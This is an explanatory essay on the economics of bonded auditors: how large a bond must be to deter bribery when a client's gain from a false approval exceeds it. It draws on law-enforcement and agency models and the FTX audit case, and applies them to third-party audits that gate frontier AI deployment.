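# Bonded auditors when a deployment is worth far more than their bond

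## What a bonded auditor is and why the size of the bond matters

A bonded auditor is an outside examiner that puts up its own money to guarantee its verdict. It loses the money if someone later proves that it approved what it knew to be unfit, and otherwise gets it back. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1970s as a way to keep police officers, inspectors and employees honest, and blockchain systems have used a version of them since the 2010s. The recurring difficulty is that the client is often much richer than the auditor, so it may be able to pay a bribe larger than the bond out of its profits.

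Suppose an inspector has posted a $10 million bond and must approve or refuse a new product whose approval is worth $100 million to its maker. The inspector's tests show that the product is unsafe. The maker would earn nothing from the product after a refusal, so it offers the inspector $30 million to approve it. Even if both know that the truth will come out and the inspector will lose the whole bond, the inspector gains $20 million and the maker gains $70 million. Any bribe between $10 million and $100 million leaves both better off than an honest refusal would. If the chance of discovery is only 50%, the inspector's expected loss falls to $5 million, so a smaller bribe would be enough. These figures assume that the inspector keeps the bribe and the maker keeps its profits. Penalties on the maker would narrow the range of bribes that benefit both, but even if discovery were certain, they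 would have to reach $90 million to eliminate it.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, apply the same logic to law enforcers, such as a building inspector who ignores a code violation. Where nobody punishes bribery, an offender facing a $10,000 fine will pay anything less to avoid it, and the enforcer will take anything above zero, so there is always a bribe that both would accept. Its size depends on who bargains harder; in one example it is $7,000. The model assumes that the two always reach a deal, but Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons why some would not. A wary offender will foresee that an enforcer who has taken a bribe can come back for more, and each side may misjudge what the other would pay or accept. Neither obstacle protects the public much. The inspector can give the evidence to the offender, and an inspector who hopes for further bribes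 has good reason to keep his word.

A bond raises the smallest bribe an auditor will accept for an approval. To prevent the bribe, the penalties that the two sides expect must add up to at least their combined gain. If the approval is worth $100 million, a $10 million bond falls far short.

### The parties and the order of events

Before an audit begins, the auditor posts a bond with a holder who can keep it safe. The auditor then examines the client and approves or refuses. Someone else relies on that verdict, such as a regulator deciding whether to license the product or a customer deciding whether to buy it. After an approval, the client starts to earn. It may take months or years for anyone to learn that the product was unfit, and some defects are never discovered. If evidence does emerge, the bond is forfeited, or taken, only after a court or some other judge decides that the auditor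 knew.

The timing favours corruption because the client starts earning immediately, while the auditor loses the bond late or never. If the holder returns the bond after one year and evidence of corruption appears in the second year, the holder can no longer take it.

It also matters who holds the money and who judges the breach. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, model a worker who posts a bond, loses it along with his wage if the employer catches him shirking, and otherwise receives both. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds has a motive to accuse an honest worker of shirking. A common suggestion is to send forfeited bonds to a third party, such as a charity, so that the employer gains nothing. Dickens and colleagues answer that the employer can still use the threat of forfeiture to extract harder work or lower pay, and they ask whether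 their readers would trust them with $10,000 that they could only give away. They doubt that this fear limits bonds in ordinary jobs. It deserves more weight in an audit, because a client with any power over the bond could threaten an auditor who was about to refuse approval. An auditor who distrusts whoever judges the breach will not post a large bond.

A corrupt verdict here means an approval that the auditor knows is unwarranted but gives in exchange for money, future business or some other advantage. An auditor who tests carefully but misses a defect has made a mistake, not a corrupt verdict. A bond that punished such mistakes as corruption would push auditors to refuse doubtful cases or charge heavily for the risk.

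The client's gain is how much more a corrupt approval is worth to the client than an honest refusal. If the maker in the opening case could repair its product and win an honest approval six months later, the gain would be the cost of the repair and the delay, which might be far below $100 million. The gain does not include harm to the public. If a product might injure thousands of people but would earn its maker very little, a modest bond could be enough to keep the inspector honest.

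Economists call an arrangement incentive compatible when the auditor earns the most by giving an honest verdict. The term describes the auditor's payoffs, not their character. Many auditors would turn down $30 million on principle, but a large enough bond matters to people who have to rely on the verdict without knowing whether their auditor would.

### How a bond differs from insurance, a fine and a reputation

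In ordinary commerce, "bonded" is used more loosely, often to describe a contractor for whom a surety company has promised to pay. The customer collects from the surety, and the contractor loses only what the surety can recover from him. Insurance moves the loss still further from the person who caused it. The insurer compensates the victims, and the auditor pays the excess on the policy and a higher premium the following year. That is a sensible way to deal with honest mistakes, but it does little to deter corruption, because the insurer would bear most of the loss if the auditor sold a verdict. Many policies also exclude deliberate fraud, in which case the victims may get nothing from the insurer.

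A fine falls on the wrongdoer, but the authorities collect it afterwards, from whatever is left. Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine in their model at the offender's wealth. Landes and Posner (1974) make the same assumption in *The Private Enforcement of Law* and conclude that a fine beyond the offender's resources deters no more than one that just exhausts them. An audit firm with $2 million in assets has no more to fear from a $200 million fine than from a $2 million one, and its owners may have withdrawn even that money before the case reaches court. A bond prevents such withdrawals because someone else already holds the money, but its size is still limited because an auditor can post only what it has or can borrow.

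Reputation puts an auditor's future income at risk. Landes and Posner observe that most contracts need no court, because each side knows that the other can take its business elsewhere. An auditor can lose business in the same way if people stop believing its verdicts. Suspicion alone can cause that loss, whereas forfeiture of a bond requires proof. How much the risk deters an auditor depends on how much future work it expects, and on whether the people who assign that work prefer a strict auditor to a lenient one. The value of a reputation therefore has to be forecast, while the size of a bond is known from the day the auditor posts it.

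### From law enforcers to blockchains

The modern form of the idea comes from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, by the University of Chicago economists Becker and Stigler (1974). They considered how to stop law enforcers from taking bribes, either by paying them rewards or by requiring them to post bonds.

A well-paid job can serve as a bond. *Corruption Lecture*, which Olken presents to economics students at MIT, describes a version of this model in which the enforcers may be police officers or auditors. An official who takes a bribe keeps it if he escapes detection, but if he is caught, he falls back on whatever he could earn elsewhere. Dismissal therefore costs him only the difference between the two wages, and an official who earns no more than the market rate has nothing to lose. Rasmusen, another economist, calls this the bonding model and offers a rival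 explanation, that well-paid staff behave well because they want extra money less and so are less tempted to steal. That may be true of individuals, but it is harder to believe of an audit firm, whose owners can always use more revenue.

Ritter and Taylor (1997), in *Economic Models of Employee Motivation*, explain how an explicit bond can replace a high wage. A bonus large enough to keep a worker honest may cost the firm more than his work is worth. The firm can instead take a sum from him at the start and return it with interest after a satisfactory review, so that he pays for his own bonus. The sum must be large enough to outweigh the temptation to shirk even when shirking is rarely detected. In their example, a worker would pay a dollar for an extra hour at the water cooler, and his manager notices such absences one time in a hundred. A one-dollar penalty would cost him a cent on average,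 so only a penalty above a hundred dollars would keep him at his desk.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that employers should require enormous bonds and supervise very little, but they don't. Ritter and Taylor say that jobs with an explicit bond are extremely rare, and they cite the economist Carmichael, who knew of no labour market, past or present, where such bonds were widespread. Dickens and colleagues report that about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and that businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security. They attribute the lack of large bonds to laws that restrict penalty clauses in contracts and to the damage that harsh punishments do to morale. They are less persuaded that workers lack the cash, since most have some savings and employers do not ask even for those.

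Bonds face different obstacles with an audit firm than with a new employee. Negotiating a contract with a large deposit is ordinary business for a company. Workforce morale is a smaller obstacle, but lack of cash is a bigger one because the temptation can be worth more than everything the firm owns. The rarity of bonds in employment is therefore weak evidence that they would fail for auditors, but it does mean that labour markets offer little experience of how large explicit bonds work.

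Delayed pay is a more familiar substitute for a bond. Ritter and Taylor describe the economist Lazear's theory that firms underpay people early in their careers and overpay them later, which gives long-serving employees something to lose. The threat fades as retirement approaches and fewer payments remain, just as an audit firm has less reason to worry about its reputation if it expects to close or sell up soon. The threat can last longer if the firm can also withhold a pension. Some American states take pensions from police officers for misconduct. In *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, Johnsen and Marcus (2020) find lower rates of misconduct in states with stronger forfeiture laws, though they call their evidence casual.

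Blockchains also use bonds, because they have few other ways to punish cheating. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central owner, so there is no employer to dismiss a cheat and often no known person to sue, but the system can take away money deposited in advance. On Ethereum, which has worked this way since 2022, the operators who confirm transactions must first deposit coins. Engineers call these operators validators, the deposit a stake, and its forfeiture slashing. A validator that signs two conflicting versions of the ledger loses part of its stake. Other systems ask holders of a digital token to deposit it and vote on a disputed question of fact, and penalise those whose votes go against the final result.

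Slashing works well for validators because two contradictory signatures prove the offence, and software can check them without a judge. But an auditor's signature can't prove that the auditor knew a product was unsafe. Voting on questions of fact is more like auditing, but voters are penalized for disagreeing with the other voters, who may be wrong or bribed.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

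*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties with deep access to confidential information verify the safety and security claims of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the evidence would stay secret, so readers could not check an auditor's verdict themselves and would have to trust that the auditor had no reason to shade it. The proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, an overseer that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, and an urgent search for ways of paying auditors that make them depend less on the companies they examine. A bond would be a further safeguard, and how large it needs to be depends on what the verdict controls. A developer has little reason to pay to suppress a critical report that it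 is free to ignore. Under a deployment gate, which forbids releasing a model without an auditor's approval, a corrupt verdict could be worth as much to the developer as the release itself.

Anyone who wants to know whether a particular bond is large enough has to estimate five quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | What the auditor forfeits for a corrupt verdict | $10 million |
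| Gain | What the client gains privately from a corrupt approval over an honest refusal | $100 million |
| Punishment probability | The chance that someone discovers a corrupt verdict, proves it and actually punishes it | Certain at first, then even odds |
| Client penalty | What the client loses if that happens | None |
| Reward | What the auditor earns by honestly reporting a failing | None |

Of the bond, the client's gain and the probability of punishment, only the bond is easy to establish, because the auditor and the holder agree on it in advance. The client's gain is harder because the client knows it best and has a strong incentive to understate it. The probability of punishment is harder still, because there is no record of corrupt verdicts that nobody discovers.

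## Writing down when honesty pays

A bond keeps an auditor honest if the smallest bribe the auditor would take is more than the client would pay. Polinsky and Shavell turn that comparison into a formula. They start with a model in which bribery goes unpunished, then add a chance that someone discovers the bribe, a penalty on each side if that happens, and a reward for an enforcer who reports the violation instead of taking a bribe. The same algebra applies to clients and auditors if the client's gain replaces the fine that an offender escapes.

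Below, G is the client's gain, B the auditor's bond, F the client's penalty, q the probability of punishment, r the auditor's reward and b the bribe.

### The smallest bribe and the largest

An auditor who refuses the bribe and reports the failing earns r. An auditor who accepts it gets b but has a chance q of losing the bond, which amounts to an expected loss of qB. The auditor therefore profits from corruption only if

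b > r + qB

The client receives G, hands over b and expects to lose qF in penalties. It profits only if

b < G − qF

Some bribe can satisfy both inequalities only if r + qB is less than G − qF. Rearranged, that means a deal exists exactly when

q(B + F) < G − r

The honesty condition is the reverse:

q(B + F) ≥ G − r

The left side is the total penalty that the client and auditor expect. The right side is their joint gain from a bribe, which is the client's gain minus the reward the auditor gives up. The bribe drops out because it only moves money from one to the other. When the two sides are equal, nobody gains from a bribe, and Polinsky and Shavell assume that nobody pays one.

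In the 
inspector and maker example, the approval is still worth $100 million and the bond is still $10 million, but the maker now faces a $50 million penalty, the chance of punishment is one in five, and there is no reward. The inspector expects to lose $2 million and the maker $10 million. Their expected penalties total $12 million, against a combined gain of $100 million, so any bribe between $2 million and $90 million leaves both expecting to gain.

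The smallest bond that would stop them is (G − r)/q − F. Dividing $100 million by 0.2 gives $500 million, and subtracting the maker's $50 million penalty leaves $450 million. An inspector with that much to lose would want at least $90 million, which is the most the maker would pay. This minimum bond depends heavily on the chance of punishment.

| Chance of punishment | Inspector's minimum bribe with a $10m bond | Maker's maximum bribe | Smallest sufficient bond |
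|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10m | $50m | $50m |
| 50% | $5m | $75m | $150m |
| 20% | $2m | $90m | $450m |
| 10% | $1m | $95m | $950m |

A bond larger than any plausible bribe is safe only if punishment is certain. Suppose the maker offers $30 million to an inspector with a $50 million bond. If the chance of punishment is one in five, the inspector expects to lose $10 million and comes out $20 million ahead. The maker can also see the size of the bond before making an offer, and can raise the offer to match. The expected loss from the bond, rather than its face value, therefore has to reach the most that the maker would pay.

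### What happens to the bribe after discovery

So far the auditor has kept the bribe whatever happened. Polinsky and Shavell assume instead that when a bribe comes to light, the enforcer has to give it back before either side pays a penalty. The auditor then keeps the bribe only with probability 1 − q, so it profits if

(1 − q)b − qB > r

and the client profits if

(1 − q)b + qF < G

Both limits on the bribe are now higher, because each is divided by 1 − q. In the maker's case, the range rises from $2 million–$90 million to $2.5 million–$112.5 million. The maker can offer more than the approval is worth because it has a one-in-five chance of getting the money back. The honesty condition stays the same, because returning the bribe doesn't change the two parties' combined gain.

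Polinsky and Shavell chose this assumption for convenience. Without it, the bribe would increase the enforcer's wealth available to pay a fine and reduce the offender's, and they would have had to track both. The assumption matters much only when discovery is certain. The bribe is then always returned and is worth nothing to the auditor, so even a tiny bond would be enough. The $50 million in the top row of the table is for an auditor who keeps the bribe.

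The condition does change if the state confiscates the bribe. On discovery, the auditor loses the bribe and the client doesn't get it back, so confiscation adds to the pair's total penalty. In the maker's case, this lowers the sufficient bond from $450 million to $360 million. The reduction is useful, but it applies only to bribes that the authorities can find and seize, and a promise of future business leaves them much less to seize.

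### What counts as gain and what counts as a penalty

Because the client's gain leaves out harm to the public, the maker's sufficient bond would be $450 million whether its product could cause $1 million of damage or $10 billion. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the offence does $1,500 of harm, but the offender pays a bribe almost five times as large because it lets him avoid the fine. They consider harm separately, when they ask how much the state should spend on catching offenders.

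Public harm can still affect the bond indirectly if the client has to pay for some of it. Damages that the client would owe whether or not anyone proved a bribe reduce its gain from a false approval, while damages that it would owe only after such proof count as part of its penalty. In either case the client can't pay more than it has, so a client that could cause far more damage than it could pay for may still find a false approval very profitable.

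A dollar of penalty on the client deters as much as a dollar on the auditor. The auditor's penalty raises the smallest bribe it will accept, the client's penalty lowers the largest bribe it will pay, and the bribe fails when the two amounts meet. If the inspector's bond stayed at $10 million, a $490 million penalty on the maker would have the same effect as a $450 million bond with the original $50 million penalty. This matters when the client is much richer than the auditor. But the two penalties are interchangeable only if they are equally likely. Where it is easier to seize a bond than to fine a large company, each penalty has to be multiplied by its probability.

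The penalty also has to fall on whoever decides to pay the bribe. *Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu, 1994) describes a manager who wants to keep a failing project going because he enjoys running it, although closing it would be better for the shareholders. He bribes the auditor with his own money. A fine on the company would cost the shareholders a great deal but might cost him very little, so counting the whole fine as the client's penalty would make a weak bond look sufficient.

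Polinsky and Shavell let an offender who is caught bribing escape the original fine, reasoning that the penalty for bribery can be just as large. The equivalent here would be to let a client keep all the profits from its approval after the truth came out. If a regulator would instead withdraw the approval, the client's penalty has to include the profits it would then lose. The maker's $50 million, for example, might consist of a $20 million fine and $30 million in lost sales.

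A penalty for failing an audit raises the sufficient bond, whereas a penalty for corrupting the auditor lowers it. Suppose a regulator fines any maker $40 million if its product fails inspection. An honest refusal then costs the maker $40 million more, so its gain from a false approval rises to $140 million and the sufficient bond rises from $450 million to $650 million. If the regulator imposed the same fine only for bribery, the sufficient bond would fall to $410 million. Even if the maker also had to pay the fine for failing whenever its bribery was discovered, the bond would have to be $610 million, because the fine adds its full amount to the maker's gain but only a fifth of that to its expected penalty.

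Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, find this effect in a model of shareholders who hire an auditor to check on a manager. A heavier punishment for the manager increases the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Garoupa and Jellal, in *Information Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, extend Polinsky and Shavell's framework to cases where the parties have private information. They conclude that the best fine for the original offence may be below the maximum, because a higher fine makes collusion more likely and forces the government to spend more on detecting it.

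Polinsky and Shavell themselves recommend the maximum fine. They reason that a higher fine also raises the bribe, which makes offending more expensive even for people who expect to bribe their way out. The disagreement is partly about aims. Someone who wants fewer unsafe products may accept a few bought verdicts in exchange for stronger deterrence, but anyone who has to rely on the verdict has more reason to heed Garoupa and Jellal's warning.

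### What a bond achieves when it falls short

If the condition fails, the bribe in Polinsky and Shavell's formula equals the amount needed to cover the reward the enforcer gives up and the penalty he risks, plus a share of the remainder set by his bargaining power. The inspector with a $10 million bond needs $2 million to break even, which leaves $88 million to divide. An equal split would make the bribe $46 million.

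A bond too small to keep the auditor honest still makes corruption more expensive. With that equal split, the maker's bribe and expected penalty add up to $56 million. Raising the bond to $200 million, less than half the amount needed, would increase the total to $75 million. The maker would then have a stronger reason to spend the money on making the product safe.

Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which the best available policy doesn't eliminate bribery. The offender and the enforcer can each be fined $10,000 for bribery, and the chance of discovery is 10%, so their combined expected fine is $2,000. A bribe saves the offender a $10,000 fine for the offence, while the enforcer gives up a reward of only $638, so bribery continues, at $7,546 per bribe. Even so, people now commit an offence only if they expect to gain at least $935 from it, compared with $539 when the state did nothing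 about corruption. The policy therefore succeeds if the aim is to reduce offences, but it is less useful to a customer who relies on an inspector's approval to choose a product, because inspectors would still take bribes to approve unsafe products.

### Contracts that leave no room for a side deal

Economists who study organisations have a more general version of the honesty condition. They call a contract collusion-proof if it leaves the monitor and the person being monitored with no side deal that would benefit both. Acemoglu credits Tirole (1986) with showing why such contracts are necessary. When an owner who can't watch a manager hires a monitor, the monitor and manager have a reason to make deals at the owner's expense. The owner has to set the monitor's pay, rewards and penalties so that they gain nothing from such deals.

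In Acemoglu's model, an auditor sometimes discovers that a project is bad, and the manager can then offer a bribe, up to a fixed sum, to suppress the news. If the auditor accepts and the project fails, the shareholders sue, and a court may find the auditor liable. An auditor that earns a flat salary plus a reward for reporting bad news, and weighs risks by their average cost, stays honest when the reward plus the expected fine is at least as large as the largest bribe. This is the honesty condition, except that the largest bribe is what the manager can pay rather than what he stands to gain.

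That difference could make a smaller bond sufficient. If the maker could not pay out more than $20 million without its own accountants noticing, a $100 million bond would be enough at a one-in-five chance of punishment. But the limit has to cover every way the client can reward the auditor. Acemoglu notes that people often suggest collusion takes the form of management consultancy contracts and lucrative fees for other services. A large client can usually find a plausible reason to buy something from an audit firm.

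In Kofman and Lawarree's model, collusion-proof contracts also leave production below the ideal level, even if punishments are unlimited and audits are free. The model includes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and expensive external auditors, who never collude. The best contract may involve bringing in external auditors at random. This solution depends on having someone who cannot be bribed, and Polinsky and Shavell make a similar assumption about the officials who look for bribery. A bonded auditor is already an outsider whose honesty is in question, so a second auditor brought in to check it would have to satisfy an honesty condition of its own.

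### Whether real auditors would take the bribe

When the honesty condition fails, a profitable bribe exists, but someone still has to offer it and someone has to accept it. How often that happens is unknown. Polinsky and Shavell say they know of no systematic data on the extent of corruption in law enforcement, although the press reports it frequently.

Bribes are hard to arrange because the client has to approach an auditor who might report the offer, and then move the money without leaving a trail. *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion* explains that economists often represent such difficulties as a transaction cost, so that some of the bribe is lost on the way. If half of every payment were lost, the most that the inspector could receive would fall from $90 million to $45 million, and the sufficient bond would fall to $225 million. A $10 million bond would still be far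 too small. It would be sufficient only if concealment used up almost 98 cents of every dollar. The paper also criticises this method for taking the size of the transaction cost as given, when it may change with the firm's circumstances.

A client can also pay the auditor not to look for defects, which is safer than paying it to hide one it has found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds such advance payments to Tirole's model, in which the monitor is usually paid to misreport what it has already found. An auditor that has skipped the decisive test has no incriminating result on file and can claim it never knew about the defect. A bond forfeited only for a knowingly false approval would be easy to evade this way unless its terms also covered tests the auditor deliberately skipped.

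The parties may also have trouble trusting each other. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the offender can blackmail the enforcer too, by threatening to expose him unless he returns some of the bribe, but they add that the two can avoid leaving a record of the payment. The maker's threat would be weak in any case, because exposure would cost the maker $50 million and the inspector only $10 million. Felli and Hortalavallve, in *Preventing Collusion through Discretion*, study what it costs to break a corrupt agreement and find that giving middle managers more power can prevent them from colluding with the workers below them, provided that the colluders have private information. Distrust can therefore protect an organisation, but that protection is hard to quantify when setting the size of a bond.

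Distrust between the client and the auditor matters most when they will never deal with each other again. In a long relationship, they may not need to agree on a bribe. Acemoglu shows that an auditor that earns more from a client than it could elsewhere may conceal bad news to avoid dismissal. The future work then takes the place of the bribe, so there is no payment to trace or promise to break.

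Private information can prevent a deal even between people who trust each other. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) consider a principal who randomizes the monitor's incentives and lets only the monitor know what they are. Suppose the inspector's bond is equally likely to be $10 million or $400 million, and the maker can make a single offer without knowing which. Only an inspector with the small bond would accept an offer just above $2 million, while an inspector with either bond would accept one just above $80 million. The maker does better with the low offer, since an even chance of an $88 million profit is worth more than a certain $10 million. Half of its attempts therefore fail. A known bond of $205 million, the average of the two, would not have stopped any of them.

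The example depends on the size of the inspector's bond staying secret. An inspector who could prove the size of its bond could ask for a larger bribe, and the bribe would go ahead. Ortner and Chassang find that whether random incentives help depends on what private information the parties already have, which an official deciding whether to rely on a bond will rarely know.

Auditors who would refuse any bribe don't need a bond, but others have scruples that enough money could overcome. If the inspector would need an extra $30 million to live with a false verdict, its minimum bribe rises from $2 million to $32 million and the sufficient bond falls from $450 million to $300 million. But setting a smaller bond because the auditors seem decent would be rash, since outsiders can't measure scruples and a client that chooses its own auditor has a reason to look for one with few.

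All of these calculations treat a one-in-five chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $2 million. Most people are more cautious than that about large losses, and Polinsky and Shavell note that cautious people are easier to deter. But this effect may be small compared with the gap a bond has to close. A common way to represent caution is to treat every doubling of a person's wealth as equally valuable. An inspector with those preferences, whose bond was everything it owned, would want about $3.2 million instead of $2 million to risk the bond, and the maker would still be willing to pay up to $90 million.

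In Acemoglu's model, an honest auditor also demands higher pay if it is cautious, because a court can fine it for failing to notice that a project was bad. If the auditor can also invent bad news, the threat of a lawsuit only raises the shareholders' costs, but if the auditor needs evidence to report bad news, a moderate level of liability is cheapest. Taking the bond only on proof that the auditor knew of the problem would spare honest auditors most of this risk. But such proof is hard to get, and the bond would have to be larger to make up for the lower chance of punishment.

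## Counting what the auditor can lose

An auditor whose corrupt verdict is exposed loses its bond. It may also lose its other clients and its licence, and the person who signed the approval may face punishment. All of these losses deter corruption, so the inspector with a $10 million bond has more than $10 million at stake. It is easy to overstate the total by counting the same loss twice or including one that falls on somebody who had no say in the verdict.

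### Future profits as a bond

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) explain how a firm's future sales can serve as a bond. In their model, customers can't judge quality before buying, and no court enforces the seller's promises. A seller can pass off low-quality goods as high-quality ones and make an unusually large profit, but only once, because every customer hears about it and stops buying. The seller stays honest if the profits it expects from honest trade are worth more today than that single gain.

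In a perfectly competitive market, however, the price covers only costs, so the seller has no future profits to lose and always cheats. Customers who want quality have to pay more than the goods cost to make, and the premium gives the seller a reason to keep its promises. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because people trusted them with precious metals. By the same reasoning, a client that always hires the cheapest auditor will get one with little reason to protect its reputation.

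Suppose the inspector is a firm that earns $20 million a year in profit from all its clients and expects to do so indefinitely. Future income is worth less than money in hand, so at a discount rate of 10% a year, next year's $20 million is worth about $18.2 million today and the following year's about $16.5 million. All the future profits together are worth $20 million divided by 0.10, or $200 million. If exposure would destroy the business, the honesty condition should add that $200 million to the bond.

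| Loss | Who bears it | Amount | Expected loss at a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | Inspector | $10m | $2m |
| Future profits | Inspector | $200m | $40m |
| Client penalty | Maker | $50m | $10m |
| Total | Both | $260m | $52m |
| Total needed to prevent a bribe | Both | $500m | $100m |

The inspector now wants at least $42 million for a false approval instead of $2 million, but the maker will still pay up to $90 million. The bond would have to rise to $250 million for the inspector's minimum to match that.

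The chance of losing future profits may be higher than one in five, since clients can leave an auditor they merely suspect. If a corrupt verdict had a 44% chance of ruining the business, the expected penalties would reach $100 million without any increase in the bond. An auditor's reputation can therefore be enough by itself if suspicion spreads easily and clients act on it. Klein and Leffler assume that it spreads perfectly. They note that if customers forget, or new ones haven't heard about the cheating, cheating is more profitable and the premium has to be larger.

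The $200 million estimate is also generous, because the inspector loses only what it earns above what the same people and equipment could earn elsewhere. If its staff could make $12 million a year as consultants, exposure would cost it $8 million a year, worth $80 million today. The loss is larger if the firm owns a laboratory that nobody else would buy, because it can't recover the laboratory's cost by closing. The loss is smaller if the owners plan to leave soon, since five more years of $20 million annual profits are worth only about $76 million. Klein and Leffler also assume that a firm caught cheating cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Audit partners could do that unless the licensing authority bars them as well as their firm.

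DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, applies this reasoning to accounting firms and concludes that large ones should be more independent. An auditor that gives in to one client risks losing all the others, and a large firm has more of them to lose. The biggest firms may also earn more on each sale. Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) find that Britain's four largest audit firms have higher profit margins than their smaller rivals.

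The auditor's incentives depend on how much of its income comes from the client under examination. Suppose the maker provides a quarter of the inspector's profits and would leave after a refusal. Refusing then costs the inspector $50 million for certain, while a false approval costs it $42 million on average, so the inspector would do better to approve the product even without a bribe. If the maker provided only 1% of the profits, refusing would cost $2 million, and the inspector would still need a $40 million bribe to approve it.

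But a firm with more clients also has more verdicts to sell, and it can lose its reputation only once. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller that has decided to cheat increases its output to cheat as many customers as it can. If the inspector sold five verdicts, each with an independent one-in-five chance of exposure, the chance of at least one being exposed would be about 67%. Its expected loss would be $141 million, or $28 million per verdict, compared with $42 million if it sold only one. A single bond that covers several audits has the same weakness.

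An auditor that loses its licence loses much the same future income as one whose clients leave, so the $200 million should be counted only once. The licence matters more where clients don't care about an auditor's honesty, because a regulator can still close the business. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that regulators would do this to a large firm, writing that governments have deliberately avoided killing off big accounting firms because they worry about leaving too few. The firms with the most to lose may therefore be the ones that regulators are least willing to close. If the inspector has nothing to fear from its clients and expects its regulator to revoke the licence in only half of proven cases, its $200 million in future profits deters it no more than $100 million would if revocation were certain in every proven case.

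### The firm and the person who signs

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and that it ignored signs of fraud. Scholl notes that Andersen's other clients then abandoned it. Enron provided only a small part of the firm's income, so by DeAngelo's reasoning Andersen had a strong incentive to be strict.

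The firm may have thought that nobody would find out. But a firm's verdicts come from individual partners, whose interests can differ from the firm's. Suppose the inspector has 50 partners with equal shares. If the firm loses its bond and its business, the partner who signed the approval bears one-fiftieth of the $210 million, or $4.2 million. With a one-in-five chance of that happening, his expected loss is $840,000. If keeping the maker as a client adds $1 million to his pay, he gains by approving the product, although the other 49 partners together face an expected loss of more than $41 million. A maker that can deal with him privately only has to offer him more than $840,000, even though the firm's expected loss is $42 million.

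A firm could try to correct this by making partners repay any losses they cause, but few partners could repay $210 million. Other personal penalties can still deter them. A professional ban takes away future earnings, and prison can deter people who have no money left, although Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that criminal punishment is expensive for society. Each penalty counts as the amount the partner would pay to avoid it. If he would give up $10 million to avoid prison and disgrace, his minimum bribe rises by $2 million to $2.84 million, which is still a small fraction of what the maker can offer.

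Koivula and Tlaie warn that people who assess AI systems may hold shares in the developer, receive bonuses tied to its financial performance, or hope to work there later, so the private advantage need not be cash. They recommend the four-eyes principle, under which a second person must check the work. This helps most if the second person has different incentives, since a colleague whose pay depends on the same client adds little protection.

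### What FTX's auditor lost

The accounting firm Prager Metis twice gave a clean opinion on the accounts of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, diverted billions of dollars of customers' money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) alleges in its complaint that the auditors never understood FTX's dealings with Alameda, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. In 2021 Alameda's debt to FTX rose from nothing to $1.2 billion, about 44% of FTX's assets. The auditors accepted management's explanation and a confirmation that Bankman-Fried himself signed.

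Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The terms were a civil penalty of $745,000, a review of the firm's procedures by an outside consultant, and restrictions on taking new audit clients (SEC, 2024). CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* (2024) cites a ranking of Prager Metis as the 59th-largest CPA firm. FTX had reported revenue of $1 billion for 2021, according to CoinDesk's *Meet the Metaverse Nightclub–Loving Audit Firm That Presided Over FTX’s Financials* (2022), so on average it took in the amount of the penalty in less than seven hours.

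The SEC charged Prager Metis with negligence and did not allege bribery. A corrupt auditor might have paid much more, and the restrictions on new clients may have cost the firm more than the fine. Still, the case shows how small the direct penalty can be, even after a collapse has made the facts public. If $745,000 were all an auditor stood to lose, a client of FTX's size could cover it many times over.

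The complaint also describes how the enthusiasm of the partner who led the audits prevailed over his colleagues' caution. They warned him that FTX was a high-risk client in an industry the firm barely knew, and one noted that billions of dollars in assets seemed to be missing from FTX's records. In 2022, while updating the firm's marketing to crypto companies, he wrote that it needed to "leverage our relationship" with Bankman-Fried. King & Spalding's *SEC Settles with Audit Partner for Failures Related to FTX Audit* (2026) reports that the SEC barred him from practising before it as an accountant. The ban came four years after the second audit report, and he may ask for reinstatement after two years. He too settled without admitting or denying the findings.

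### Why auditors don't post more

If the inspector's reputation leaves a gap of $240 million, most auditors can't afford a bond large enough to close it. Shavell calls a party judgment-proof when it can't pay everything it might owe. The part it can't pay doesn't deter it, so it takes too little care and is too willing to take part in risky activities. In Shavell's model, a party that is liable for every accident takes no care if it has very few assets, and takes more care the more assets it has.

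Limited wealth is less of a problem when people can avoid liability by being careful. Shavell finds that under a negligence rule, where only careless parties pay, someone may take full care even if he could cause more harm than his assets would cover. A bond that an auditor forfeits only for a corrupt verdict works similarly, because an honest auditor keeps all of it. But the bond still has to outweigh the bribe, and an auditor with only $30 million can't post a $250 million bond.

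A richer surety company might guarantee the bond for a fee, but Shavell's analysis of insurance suggests that this could weaken the deterrent. Customers have good reason to be careful if their insurer can observe how careful they are and charge accordingly, but a fully insured customer takes no care if the insurer can't. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of insurance for a nuclear plant. With its own $200 million no longer at risk, the utility may neglect inspections and training that the insurer can't see. Similarly, a $450 million bond backed entirely by a surety could deter an auditor less than putting up $10 million of its own money would, unless the surety could recover its losses from the auditor or spot a corrupt verdict before anyone else did.

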